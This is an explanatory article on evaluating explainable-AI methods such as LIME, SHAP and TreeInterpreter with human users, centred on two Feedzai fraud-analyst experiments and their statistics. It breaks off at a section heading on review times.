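# Human-in-the-loop evaluation of explainable AI methods using user feedback on rendered explanations

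## Models, explainers, screens and feedback

Human-in-the-loop evaluation of explainable AI tests explanation methods on the people who would use them. Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to make the outputs of complicated models understandable. Much of the field's work is on programs that describe what led to a single output of a trained model, such as a credit decision or a label on an X-ray. Different programs often give different explanations of the same output. One way to choose among them is to show their explanations to people, record what they do or say, and rank the programs on the results.

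In each of these experiments, the *model* is the trained system whose outputs need explaining. The *explainer* is the method that produces the explanation, as implemented in software with particular settings. The *rendering* is the explanation as it appears on a screen. A user looks at the screen and carries out a task, and the *feedback* is whatever the researchers record from that user to judge the explanation.

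### One card payment

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes a fraud detection system that a large online merchant uses on live payments. The model is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees to give each payment a fraud score from 0 to 1000. The system approves payments that score under 500 (82.1% of all payments) and rejects those over 617 (3.2%). Most of the payments in between go to a human analyst, who reviews the addresses, the items, the device and the card's history. The analyst then approves the payment, declines it, or escalates it to a senior colleague, who may contact the customer.

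Suppose a payment scores 560 and the average payment scores 320. The explainer has to account for the 240-point difference. The payment below is made up, but the format follows the merchant's case.

| What the analyst reads | Contribution to the score | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping address differs from billing address | +110 | red |
| Card is new to this shop | +70 | red |
| Three payment attempts in the last hour | +60 | red |
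| Email address in use for six years | −45 | green |
| Device is near the billing address | −30 | green |
| Basket value is typical for this shop | −20 | green |

A *feature attribution* is an explanation that gives each input feature a number for its contribution. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) describes software that displayed these attributions to analysts. It sorted the contributions by absolute size and kept the top six of 111. It then replaced internal feature names with plain descriptions, converted values into familiar units (seconds into days, for instance), and coloured each line red if the feature raised the score and green if it lowered it. In the made-up payment, the six lines add up to 145 points, and the other 105 features, which the analyst never sees, supply the remaining 95. The displayed explanation would therefore be incomplete even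 if the explainer were perfect.

Explanations can take forms other than a coloured list. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) collects twelve forms of explanation that people without technical training can follow. They include feature attributions, similar past cases, counterfactual examples (what would have had to differ for the output to change) and decision rules. For example, the analyst could have seen a similar earlier payment that turned out to be fraud.

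### LIME, SHAP and saliency maps

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple model around a single case. For the card payment, the software makes several thousand copies with some features changed and runs the fraud model on each one. It then weights each copy by its closeness to the real payment, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the two and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Finally, it fits a linear formula with only a handful of features to the weighted scores, and the coefficients of that formula are the explanation. The formula needs to hold only near this payment, and the random forest may behave quite differently elsewhere. In the paper's example, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache in green as evidence for the prediction and "no fatigue" in red as evidence against it. The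 fraud screen uses red for evidence *for* fraud, so a user who moved from one screen to the other would have to reverse the colours.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP starts from the average score of 320, the best guess when nothing about the payment is known, and reveals the features one at a time, recording how the expected score changes until it reaches 560. How many points a feature gets depends on the order. Suppose the mismatched address alone raises the expected score to 400, the new card alone raises it to 360, and the two together raise it to 500. If the address comes first, it gets 80 points and the card gets 100, but if the card comes first, it gets 40 and the address gets 140. SHAP averages over all the orders, which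 amounts to a weighted average over subsets of the other features. If the remaining features do not interact with these two, the address gets 110 and the card 70, as in the table. SHAP contributions add up exactly to the gap between the average and the score, while LIME's coefficients need not. With 111 features there are too many subsets to evaluate them all, so practical versions of SHAP estimate the averages or exploit the structure of the model.

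For images, the features are pixels, and a *saliency map* marks the ones that matter. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) compute the derivative of an image model's score for a class, such as "dog", with respect to every pixel. Each derivative measures how fast the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. One backward pass through the network, the same kind of calculation used in training, gives all the derivatives. The map shows their absolute values as brightness, using the largest value across the three channels for each pixel of a colour image. Because the sign is dropped, a bright pixel may count for or against "dog". The term "saliency map" now covers any attribution drawn as highlighting on an image or text.

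### Why two explainers disagree

Jesus and colleagues ran LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, an explainer made for tree-based models, on the same payments and model. Each explainer listed six features. On average, SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53.0% of their features, LIME and SHAP shared 41.0%, and LIME and TreeInterpreter shared 23.5%.

Much of this comes from the explainers calculating different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces disagreements to five choices that every such method makes, explicitly or implicitly. The easiest to understand is how to handle a missing feature. To find what the mismatched address contributes, the software needs a score for the payment without its address, but the model requires a value for every feature. The software can fill the gap with addresses drawn at random from other payments, or only with addresses that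 fit everything else about this payment. The two procedures agree only when the features are independent. Payment features rarely are, and random filling produces combinations that no customer would send. LIME and SHAP also use different weights. Lundberg and Lee proved that a linear fit like LIME's recovers the Shapley values under one particular set of weights, whereas LIME's inventors had chosen theirs by rule of thumb.

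Explanations sometimes conflict because of error. LIME draws its altered copies at random, and if it draws too few, a second run on the same payment can give a different list. Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually an ill-posed question, but this is a little too strong as a guide to practice.

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often encountered explainers that disagreed about the same prediction. The data scientists judged disagreement by whether the explanations had different top features, ranked features in a different order or gave them opposite signs. Hardly any compared the raw numbers, because explainers use different scales. The researchers turned these criteria into scores, the simplest being the share of the top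 *k* features that two explanations have in common, and applied them to six explainers. The extent of disagreement depended heavily on the data. On images, LIME and SHAP both scored patches of the picture and ranked them very similarly (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). Two derivative-based methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001. In 86% of responses to a follow-up questionnaire, practitioners either settled such conflicts arbitrarily, for example by choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

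### What the feedback can show

Analysts' decisions are the most direct evidence of whether an explanation helps. The merchant eventually learns which payments were fraudulent, so researchers can compute the analysts' accuracy, their recall (the share of frauds they caught) and their false positive rate (the share of legitimate payments they blocked). Escalations are also informative because they suggest doubt and cost the merchant money. Jesus and colleagues also gave some payments to all their analysts to see whether explanations increased agreement, which is an improvement only if the shared verdict is right.

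Decision time matters to any business that pays people to review cases, but it needs to be interpreted alongside accuracy, because an explanation that makes people careless also makes them faster. It is also noisy, and Jesus and colleagues call it their most volatile measure because connection problems and distraction can affect it.

In a prediction task, usually called *forward simulation*, the user sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. The analyst would guess the model's fraud score for a payment, whether or not the payment is actually fraudulent. Success is evidence that the user understands how the model behaves, but not that the model is good. Amarasinghe and colleagues object that hardly anyone's job consists of predicting a model's output. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people's performance on such a task did not predict how much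 the explanations helped them with a real task.

Ratings are a form of *self-report*, in which users state their own confidence, satisfaction or understanding. The fraud analysts in the 2021 experiment marked three statements from 1 to 5: the explanation covered the relevant information, it helped them decide faster, and it was useful. Ratings are easy to collect, but they measure what users believe about the help they got, which may not be true. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 user studies and found that explanations raised people's sense of understanding but had mixed effects on tested understanding. Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025), in *Explainability in Focus*, a report on a research seminar, recommend measuring both perceived and tested understanding in the same people, since the gap between them shows over- or underconfidence.

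Choosing between explanations is easier for users than rating them. The user sees two explanations side by side, or two models with their explanations, and picks one. The result is already a ranking, so there is no need to assume that one person's 4 equals another's. But users tend to pick what looks sensible, and an explanation can look sensible without being *faithful*, meaning that it accurately reflects what drove the model's output. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, warn against confusing the two. If the fraud model had come to rely on the last digit of the order number, a faithful explainer would put that digit at the top of the list, and analysts would mark the explainer down for a fault in the model.

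### Three classes of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations by who takes part and what they do, and most later work uses their terms. In an *application-grounded* evaluation, the intended users do their real task, as when fraud analysts review payments or doctors make diagnoses. This directly tests what the system is for, but it takes experts' time. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, explanations that humans write to help other humans with the same task.

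A *human-grounded* evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that laypeople can do it. For example, online workers might see a payment with four features and guess its fraud score. Researchers get larger samples and can control how hard the task is. A *functionally grounded* evaluation involves no people. Software calculates a *computed metric*, such as how far the fraud score falls when the top features are blanked out, or how many features the explanation contains. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend functionally grounded evaluation mainly for kinds of explanation that human experiments have already shown to work, for methods too immature to test on people, and for settings too delicate for such tests.

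Some researchers would reverse that ranking. Nauta and colleagues report the argument that user studies favour simple explanations that match what people expect, and so penalise explainers that describe the network more faithfully. This is a strong argument against relying on users' ratings and choices, but a weaker one against measuring their decisions, because an explanation that only matches what an analyst expects does not help the analyst catch more fraud.

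### Changing one part at a time

When analysts do better with one screen than with another, any difference between the screens could be the cause. To compare explainers, researchers therefore keep the model, task and rendering the same and change only the explainer. Jesus and colleagues showed LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter explanations in one common format because differences in appearance can change how people respond. They ranked the explainers only in that format, and the ranking might differ with bar charts or longer lists.

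Each version of the screen is an *arm* of the experiment, and one must be a *control arm*, which shows the same screen without the explanation. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite a study that lacked one. In it, Lundberg and colleagues had five anaesthetists use recorded surgeries to look for patients at risk of low blood oxygen. The doctors did better with a model's risk score and a SHAP explanation than with their own judgement alone. No arm showed the score by itself, so the improvement may have come entirely from the score. A stricter design adds a *placebo explanation*, which is random or irrelevant content in the same format as the real explanation.

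A study that compares models keeps the explainer and the rendering the same and changes only the model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) takes this approach without human subjects. It applies SHAP to models that agree in their predictions and finds that their attributions still differ. A user study with the same design could test which of two equally accurate fraud models gives analysts more usable reasons.

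Smaller choices, such as how features are encoded, also have to be held constant. Engineers may give a model a customer's age as a whole number or as a decade, and they seldom record the choice next to the explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measures how much such recoding shifts SHAP and LIME attributions for the same 120 cases. It also runs each explainer with several random seeds, changing nothing else, to establish a noise floor. A difference between two explanations that is smaller than this floor can't be distinguished from random variation.

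### How often researchers ask people

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (2018) described studies with human subjects as few. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers that each introduced an explanation method at a major computer science conference between 2014 and 2020. One in five included a user study, and one in three offered only hand-picked examples.

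Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found a far lower share in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Of the 18,254 papers on explainable AI they found in a large database, 253 had terms for human evaluation in the title or abstract, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had tested explanations on people. The search probably missed many such papers because it paired "human" and "user" with words such as "test", "evaluation" and "interview" but not with "study", so an abstract that mentioned only a "user study" would not have matched. The researchers reply that even a tenfold error would bring the share to only 7%. One in five is still the better estimate for papers that propose a new explainer, since 0.7% is closer to a lower bound for a much broader literature.

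The existing studies often provide weak evidence. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Many only asked participants whether an explanation was explainable, or compared the new method with an obviously worse one. Replications are even rarer, as Nava Tintarev of Maastricht University told the seminar that Stumpf and colleagues organised. In fraud review, however, researchers tested the same three explainers twice, with the same analysts but a different study design.

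## The first test with fraud analysts and its patent

The first of the two fraud experiments came from Feedzai, a company that makes fraud detection software. In July 2020 Feedzai filed for a patent on a way of choosing between explanations by testing them on the people who review a model's outputs. The following year Jesus and colleagues published an experiment of this kind, and six of the paper's seven authors are also named as inventors on the application. Their main result was that analysts were most accurate when they saw nothing from the model, even though the researchers had a commercial reason to hope that explanations would help.

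### The procedure in the patent application

Feedzai's *Human-in-the-loop evaluation for explainable artificial intelligence* (2022) describes a system that takes in a data stream, such as card payments arriving at a shop. One or more models analyse each item in the stream, and one or more explainers produce explanations of the results. The system then prepares several "candidate presentations", which are different versions of what a reviewer could see. They contain different explanations, and at least one contains none, as a control. The system gives different candidates to different reviewers in a group, monitors the test and uses the results to select a presentation.

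For the payment in the previous section that scored 560, one analyst might see the score with six reasons from SHAP, another might see it with six reasons from LIME, and a third might see only the score. After enough payments, the company would compare the analysts' results and keep the version that worked best, much as websites choose between page designs. Feedzai also sees uses for this method in risk assessment and preventive healthcare.

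Each candidate presentation combines a model, an explainer and a rendering, and the winner may differ from its rivals in more than one of these. This is acceptable for a company that only needs a good screen, but not for a researcher who wants to rank explainers. The abstract of the patent application also doesn't specify which aspects of the test to monitor or what to do when they favor different presentations, a problem that arose in the experiment.

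Feedzai filed the US application (US 2022/0027679 A1) in July 2021, and it has European and international counterparts. The European Patent Office's record under the same title (2023) showed no granted patent in the family as of October 2024. The office's search report marks one earlier work, a 2019 paper by Spinner and colleagues on a visual tool called explAIner, as a document that could by itself defeat the claim to an inventive step. The report cites two articles on evaluating explanations only as background. The commercial database Patsnap still listed the US application as pending in April 2026. Feedzai's May 2024 list of granted patents, which may be incomplete, does not include it. Applicants often have to narrow their claims before a patent office will grant them, so a future patent could cover less than the procedure above.

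### Three stages of information

Jesus and colleagues call their method XAI Test, where XAI stands for explainable AI. Researchers first write down their hypotheses and decide on the set-up and statistical tests. They then run at least three stages, each giving users more information than the last. In the fraud experiment, analysts first reviewed payments with only the payment details and history. They then reviewed a different set with the model's fraud score added, and a third set with both the score and an explanation.

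Unlike the anaesthetists' study, this design separates the effect of the score from the effect of the explanation. Jesus and colleagues used the data-only condition as their baseline, which makes sense for a merchant deciding whether to show analysts any model output. The control for judging an explainer, though, is the score without an explanation.

The payments dated from November 2019, so the merchant already knew which were fraudulent. All had scores in the range that the merchant sends to human reviewers. The researchers drew the sample so that about half the payments were fraudulent. They used 200 payments for the data-only stage, 200 for the score stage and 300 for each of three explainers, or 1,300 in all. Three professional analysts, all experienced with the system, split each set equally.

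The explainers were LIME, TreeInterpreter and TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for models built from decision trees. TreeInterpreter follows a payment down each tree and credits every change in the average score to the feature tested at that branch. The researchers ran TreeInterpreter and TreeSHAP on their default settings. LIME relies on randomly altered copies of each payment, so they fixed the random seed and had it make 5,000 copies per payment. The results from all three explainers were shown in the same format, a six-line coloured list. No arm included placebo explanations, so any six reasons in that format might have had the same effect.

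### How many payments?

The researchers had no earlier data on how accurate analysts would be, so they chose 200 payments for each of the first two stages as a compromise with the analysts' workload. They used the results from those stages to calculate how many payments they needed for each explainer.

Such a calculation requires a *significance level* (the accepted risk of declaring a difference when there is none), a *power* (the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size) and the size itself. Jesus and colleagues set these at 10%, 90% and 15 percentage points. The usual formula for comparing two proportions *p₁* and *p₂* is

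n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where *n* is the number of cases per arm, and *z₁* and *z₂* come from the normal distribution. Here they are 1.645 for the significance level and 1.282 for the power. To detect a rise in accuracy from 51% to 66%, the formula gives 181 payments per arm. Recall needs more, because only frauds count towards it. A rise in recall from 25% to 40% takes 163 frauds, or about 326 payments in a sample that is half fraud. The researchers' figure of 300 per explainer is thus reasonable for the effect they chose.

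But 15 points is a very large effect. A merchant would value an explanation that raised its analysts' accuracy by four points, but an experiment of this size would usually fail to detect an effect that small.

### The results

| What analysts saw | Payments | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Average time | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s | 0.41 |
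| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s | −0.02 |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s | 0.53 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s | 0.30 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa, in the last column, measures how far the analysts agreed with one another.

Half the sample was fraud, so guessing would give 50% accuracy, and in most arms the analysts did only a little better than that. Even in their best arm they missed nearly two thirds of the frauds. The task was hard by design, since the model could not classify these payments with confidence. The analysts also approved roughly three quarters of the payments. They may have kept the habits of their normal work, where a larger share of payments is probably legitimate.

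Jesus and colleagues conclude that the score made analysts faster but less accurate, and that explanations restored part of the lost accuracy. They suggest that the score hurt accuracy because all the payments lay near the decision threshold. An analyst could learn little from a score of 560, for example, except that the payment was up for review. Analysts who relied on the score and spent less time on the addresses and the card's history would become faster but less accurate. This is plausible, though the experiment did not directly measure the analysts' attention to anything on the screen.

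### Testing many differences at once

With five arms and several measures, some differences will look large by chance. If ten independent tests each have a 10% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 65%.

The researchers first tested all the relevant arms together, using a chi-squared test for accuracy, recall and false positives and a Kruskal–Wallis test for times and ratings. They generally compared pairs of arms only where the joint test had found a difference, and they corrected the pairwise p-values with the Holm–Bonferroni method. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the arms did not really differ. Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With three comparisons, it multiplies the smallest by three, the next by two and the last by one, stopping at the first result that exceeds the significance level. That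 comparison and all later ones count as not significant.

The drop in accuracy from data only to data and score has a published p-value of 0.08, which is significant at the 10% level Jesus and colleagues used but not at the 5% level most fields use. A plain chi-squared test on the published results gives about 0.03, and three times that is about 0.08, so the published figure probably includes Holm's correction for three comparisons. It is still not adjusted for the researchers' other tests, which covered recall, false positives and time.

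### Was data only really better?

The percentages in the table are precise enough in the original to recover the counts behind them. The data-only figures fit 92 frauds and 108 legitimate payments. Analysts caught 33 of the frauds and wrongly declined 17 of the legitimate payments. The score figures fit 104 frauds and 92 legitimate payments, with 26 frauds caught and 18 legitimate payments declined. (Four of the 200 payments seem to have dropped out.) The larger share of legitimate payments in the data-only stage favoured its accuracy, because analysts approved about three quarters of payments in both stages.

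If frauds and legitimate payments carry equal weight in every arm, accuracy is 60.1% with data only and 52.7% with the score, and the gap shrinks from 11.0 points to 7.3. A test that compares frauds only with frauds and legitimate payments only with legitimate payments gives a p-value of about 0.08, or about 0.25 after multiplying by three as a correction. The score's harm to accuracy is therefore no longer statistically significant. SHAP's equally weighted accuracy is 59.5%, so data only keeps almost no advantage over the best explainer.

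The half-and-half mix also determines how much a missed fraud counts against a wrongly declined customer when accuracy is calculated. Analysts with data only caught more frauds than analysts with LIME, but they also turned away more legitimate customers. If one payment in ten were a fraud, and recall and false positive rates stayed as they are in the table, accuracy would be 79% with data only, 82% with SHAP and 84% with LIME. LIME becomes more accurate than data only once frauds fall below about 39% of payments. Real analysts might behave differently with a different mix, so these figures are not predictions, but they show that data only was the most accurate partly because of the sample. Accuracy is also a poor guide when frauds are rare, since approving every payment would be 90% accurate if one in ten were a fraud. Amarasinghe and colleagues, who later repeated the test under more realistic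 conditions and came to different conclusions, criticise the first experiment for using metrics that do not reflect the aims of the task.

Every analyst worked first with the data only, then with the score, then with the explanations. The researchers chose this order so that analysts could get used to each new kind of information before the next, which is a fair concern when people are learning a new screen. But practice, boredom and tiredness also changed from stage to stage, so their effects are mixed with those of the information. Analysts might well have sped up in the second stage even without a score. If the software had randomly chosen which information to show for each payment, these effects would have applied equally to all three conditions.

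The tests also treat the payments as independent, although three people made all the decisions. More payments would have given a better estimate of how those three analysts respond to a score, but would not have shown whether analysts in general respond the same way. If one of the three is unusual, a third of the data in every arm comes from that person.

### No ranking on accuracy

The comparison between explainers is sounder in one respect, because it takes place within the final stage and so isn't affected by the fixed order of stages. However, each explainer had its own 300 payments, and one set may have been easier.

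With 300 payments and an accuracy near 58%, a 90% confidence interval is about ±4.7 percentage points. The interval runs from about 55% to 64% for SHAP and from about 52% to 61% for TreeInterpreter. The difference between the two is 3.2 ± 6.6 points, so the data are compatible with either explainer being better. Analysts decided 178 payments correctly with SHAP, 174 with LIME and 169 with TreeInterpreter, a range of nine payments.

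Jesus and colleagues accordingly found no significant difference between the explainers in accuracy, recall or false positives, but this is not evidence that the explainers are equally good. To detect a true difference of 3.2 points with the same power and significance level, they would have needed about 4,000 payments per explainer, more than three times the size of the whole experiment.

None of the three explainers differed significantly from the score alone, although all three had higher accuracy and fewer false positives. This comparison is the most direct test of whether explanations help. The direction of the differences is encouraging, but the evidence is too limited to conclude that they do.

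### Decision times

The results for review time were clearer. Adding the score cut the average review from 59.5 to 44.6 seconds, a 25% drop (p < 0.01). Analysts were also significantly faster with each of the three explainers than with data only, but not significantly faster than with the score alone, so there is no evidence that the explanations themselves saved time. Practice may account for some of the drop, because the data-only stage came first.

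TreeInterpreter had the lowest average time of the explainers, and the researchers report that it was significantly faster than both LIME (p below 0.01) and SHAP (p = 0.091). Compared with data only, TreeInterpreter saved 16.5 seconds on average and LIME saved 9.2, yet the published p-value is far smaller for LIME (0.0001) than for TreeInterpreter (0.09). With equal numbers of payments, one would expect the reverse.

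The explanation may lie in the test. Review times usually include a few very long ones, so the researchers used the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the times and compares those ranks instead of the averages. A few slow reviews could have raised LIME's average even if its typical review was quick. In that case, reviews of most payments were faster with LIME than with TreeInterpreter. The two p-values may also have been swapped in the paper. Either way, the claim that TreeInterpreter was fastest is less secure than its p-values suggest.

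### Agreement between the analysts

About 12.5% of the payments in each stage went to all three analysts, so each of these payments has three pairs of verdicts to compare. All three pairs agree if the verdict is unanimous, and only one does if one analyst dissents. The observed agreement is the share of pairs that agree, averaged over these payments.

People who approve most payments will often agree by accident, and *Fleiss' kappa* corrects for this. It is

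κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where *P* is the observed agreement and *Pₑ* is the agreement that random verdicts would produce if they had the same overall share of approvals. Complete agreement gives 1, and agreement at the level of chance gives 0. In the score stage, the analysts approved 77% of the shared payments. Two random verdicts would both be approvals 0.77 × 0.77 = 59% of the time and both be refusals 0.23 × 0.23 = 5% of the time, which makes *Pₑ* about 0.65. The analysts actually agreed 63.3% of the time, slightly less than chance, and hence the kappa of −0.02. With data only they had agreed 76.7% of the time, for a kappa of 0.41.

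Jesus and colleagues had expected the analysts to agree more when they had more information. They attributed the collapse in kappa to the small number of shared payments and the high share of approvals, which makes kappa very sensitive to a few disputed frauds. This is surely right, and it applies equally to LIME's kappa of 0.53, the highest of any arm. Observed agreement was 84.6% with LIME, 69.2% with TreeInterpreter and 64.1% with SHAP. These rates would result from 13 shared payments per explainer, with unanimous verdicts on ten, seven and six of them respectively. If so, the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked explainers on agreement differ by only four unanimous verdicts.

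### LIME's repeated reasons

After each payment in the final stage, the analysts rated the explanation for coverage, speed and usefulness. Most answers were neutral and almost none were extreme. Coverage ratings did not differ significantly between explainers (p = 0.238). Speed ratings did, with LIME's differing significantly from those of both SHAP and TreeInterpreter. Usefulness ratings differed in the joint test, but no pair of explainers differed significantly after correction. TreeInterpreter had the most positive answers, and the researchers describe LIME as the analysts' least preferred explainer.

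They suspect that LIME's explanations were too repetitive. Across the payments in the experiment, TreeInterpreter used 107 of the model's 111 features in at least one explanation and SHAP used 89, while LIME used only 34. LIME's most common feature appeared in 89.7% of its explanations, compared with 45.3% for TreeInterpreter's. An analyst who sees the same line on nine payments out of ten will soon stop reading it, since it doesn't help tell one payment from another.

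Low variety is not always a fault, since a faithful explainer would keep listing the same few features if the model really did base most of its decisions on them. SHAP and TreeInterpreter gave much more varied explanations of the same model, which is evidence against this possibility but doesn't rule it out, because the three methods calculate different things. LIME's settings may be the cause. If its weighting hardly distinguishes altered copies that are close to the payment from those that are far away, the formula it fits will describe the model's general behavior instead of its decision on that payment, and the same features will keep appearing.

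The link between the variety of features in the explanations and the ratings is still a guess, though a sensible one. SHAP used fewer features than TreeInterpreter and was also rated less favourably, which fits the idea, but three explainers are too few to prove much, and they differ in more than variety. A direct test would keep the explainer fixed and vary the repetition, for instance by hiding any feature that had appeared in most of the recent explanations. Repetition could also explain why LIME's analysts agreed so often, since people who keep reading the same reasons may settle on the same rule of thumb, whether or not it is a good one.

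### Which version would the procedure select?

The method in Feedzai's patent application ends by selecting an explainer, and in these results the choice depends heavily on the criterion. Among the explainers, SHAP had the highest accuracy and recall. LIME had the fewest false positives and the most agreement. TreeInterpreter had the lowest average time and the best ratings. If catching frauds were the only criterion, the best choice in this sample would have been to show neither the score nor any explanations.

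The explainers differed significantly on the measures least connected to the merchant's losses, so statistical significance is not enough to choose between them. Analysts' time costs money, but the explainers' average decision times differed by at most seven seconds, and one missed fraud could easily cost more than many such savings. The ratings are three people's opinions of the help they received. To choose on better grounds, the merchant would have to put a price on each missed fraud, each customer wrongly turned away and each minute of an analyst's time, and compare the total cost of each arm.

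## The fraud test repeated under working conditions

Amarasinghe and colleagues put such a price on the analysts' errors and ran the experiment again. The team came from Carnegie Mellon University, Stanford and Feedzai, and four of its members had worked on the first study. They released a first version of the paper in June 2022 and published the final one in March 2024. They used the same merchant, fraud model, three explainers and three analysts, but chose payments the analysts had not seen.

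The researchers found no evidence that any of the explainers helped, and they call this a drastically different conclusion from the first study's. But the two studies' findings about the explanations are largely the same. Their results differ on the fraud score, which made analysts less accurate in the first experiment and more accurate in the second.

### Closer to the analysts' real job

In the first study, half the payments were fraudulent and analysts could only approve or decline them. Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the actual fraud rate of 15% and let analysts escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they do at work. No senior colleague took part, so the researchers assumed that every escalated payment would end in the right decision and added ten minutes to the time for each one.

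They also used more payments, 500 in each of seven arms. Five arms repeated those of the first study, and the other two were placebo arms. One placebo arm used randomly picked features as the explanation. The other used details that have nothing to do with fraud, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp or the last two digits of the customer's IP address.

The irrelevant details are a stricter placebo than the random lists, because randomly chosen features can be relevant by chance. If the random lists had six lines, like the real ones, and each of the model's 111 features was equally likely to appear, about one random list in three would share at least one feature with SHAP's list for the same payment.

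After each payment, analysts in every arm rated how confident they were and whether they had enough information. The first study had asked for ratings only when analysts saw an explanation, so nobody could tell whether they would have felt as well informed without one. The researchers also interviewed each analyst at the end.

### Percent dollar regret

Accuracy treats a missed $20 fraud and a missed $2,000 fraud alike, and it treats both as no worse than turning away an honest customer. Amarasinghe and colleagues replaced it as the main measure with *percent dollar regret*, the share of the possible revenue that the merchant loses through wrong decisions:

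PDR = [(β + δλ) × B + α × M] / [(1 + λ) × L]

Here *B* is the dollar value of the legitimate payments that analysts blocked, *M* is the value of the frauds they approved, and *L* is the value of all the legitimate payments. The other symbols are weights:

- λ is the customer's expected future business, as a multiple of the present payment. The researchers set it at 3, so a legitimate sale is worth 4 times its value.
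- β is the chance that a blocked customer abandons the purchase instead of paying some other way (0.5), and δ is the chance that the customer never comes back (0.1). A wrongly blocked sale therefore costs 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 of its value.
- α is the cost of a missed fraud, 3 times its value. The merchant refunds the card's owner, loses the goods and pays a surcharge. Lax checks may also attract more fraudsters and bring penalties from card processors.

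A fraud that analysts block brings in nothing and costs nothing, so it does not appear in the formula.

The paper lists α as −3, which is right for a term in the merchant's revenue. But the regret formula adds up losses, so the weight there has to be +3. With −3, each missed fraud would lower the regret.

Suppose analysts review ten payments of $100 each, two of them fraudulent. The eight legitimate payments could bring in 8 × $100 × 4 = $3,200. If the analysts block two honest customers and make no other mistake, they lose 2 × $80 = $160, a regret of 5%. If they approve both frauds instead, they lose 2 × $300 = $600, or 18.75%. Their accuracy is 80% in both cases. The size of the payment also matters, since missing a $20 fraud costs $60, less than the $80 lost by blocking a $100 sale.

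These weights imply that analysts should decline a payment when the chance of fraud exceeds 0.8/3.8, or about 21%. An analyst aiming for accuracy would decline only when it exceeded 50%. With 15% fraud, approving everything would give an accuracy of 85%, which is higher than the analysts achieved in any arm. That policy would have a regret of about 13% if frauds and legitimate payments had the same average value, and the analysts had lower regret than that in every arm.

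The researchers chose the weights after the experiment, using the data and the analysts' advice. This gave them some freedom to favour one result, but they report that their findings held when they tried other weights.

### Decisions in the seven arms

| What analysts saw | Regret | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Escalated | Average time | Time without escalation charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
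| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79.2 s | 44 s |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51.3 s | 38 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67.3 s | 48 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 65.6 s | 49 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 57.7 s | 42 s |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56.3 s | 49 s |
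| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62.2 s | 53 s |

The last column subtracts 600 seconds for each escalated payment from the published average.

Adding the score raised accuracy by about six percentage points (p = 0.03). The whole gain came from blocking fewer honest customers, since analysts caught about half the frauds with or without the score. A missed fraud costs nearly four times as much as a blocked sale of the same size, so regret barely changed.

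None of the explainers differed significantly from the score alone, or from one another, in regret, accuracy, recall, false positives or escalations. All three had higher regret than the score alone in this sample, but the differences are small compared with the uncertainty. Each arm contained only about 75 frauds, and missed frauds account for most of the regret. Even if every payment had the same value, the 90% confidence interval for the difference between two arms would extend about 1.9 points either way. Real payments vary in value, which widens the interval.

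LIME's regret of 11.6%, the highest in the table, shows how much a few large payments can affect the result. If all payments had been worth the same, LIME's error rates would have given a regret of just under 10%, slightly lower than SHAP's or TreeInterpreter's. The mistakes in LIME's arm must have involved larger payments, and nothing in the design suggests that LIME caused this.

The experiment therefore can't rule out a benefit that the merchant would care about. By the researchers' weights, one point of regret is worth about $3.40 per payment reviewed, for payments of $100. The experiment would probably not have detected a one-point improvement from explanations.

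### Slower reviews

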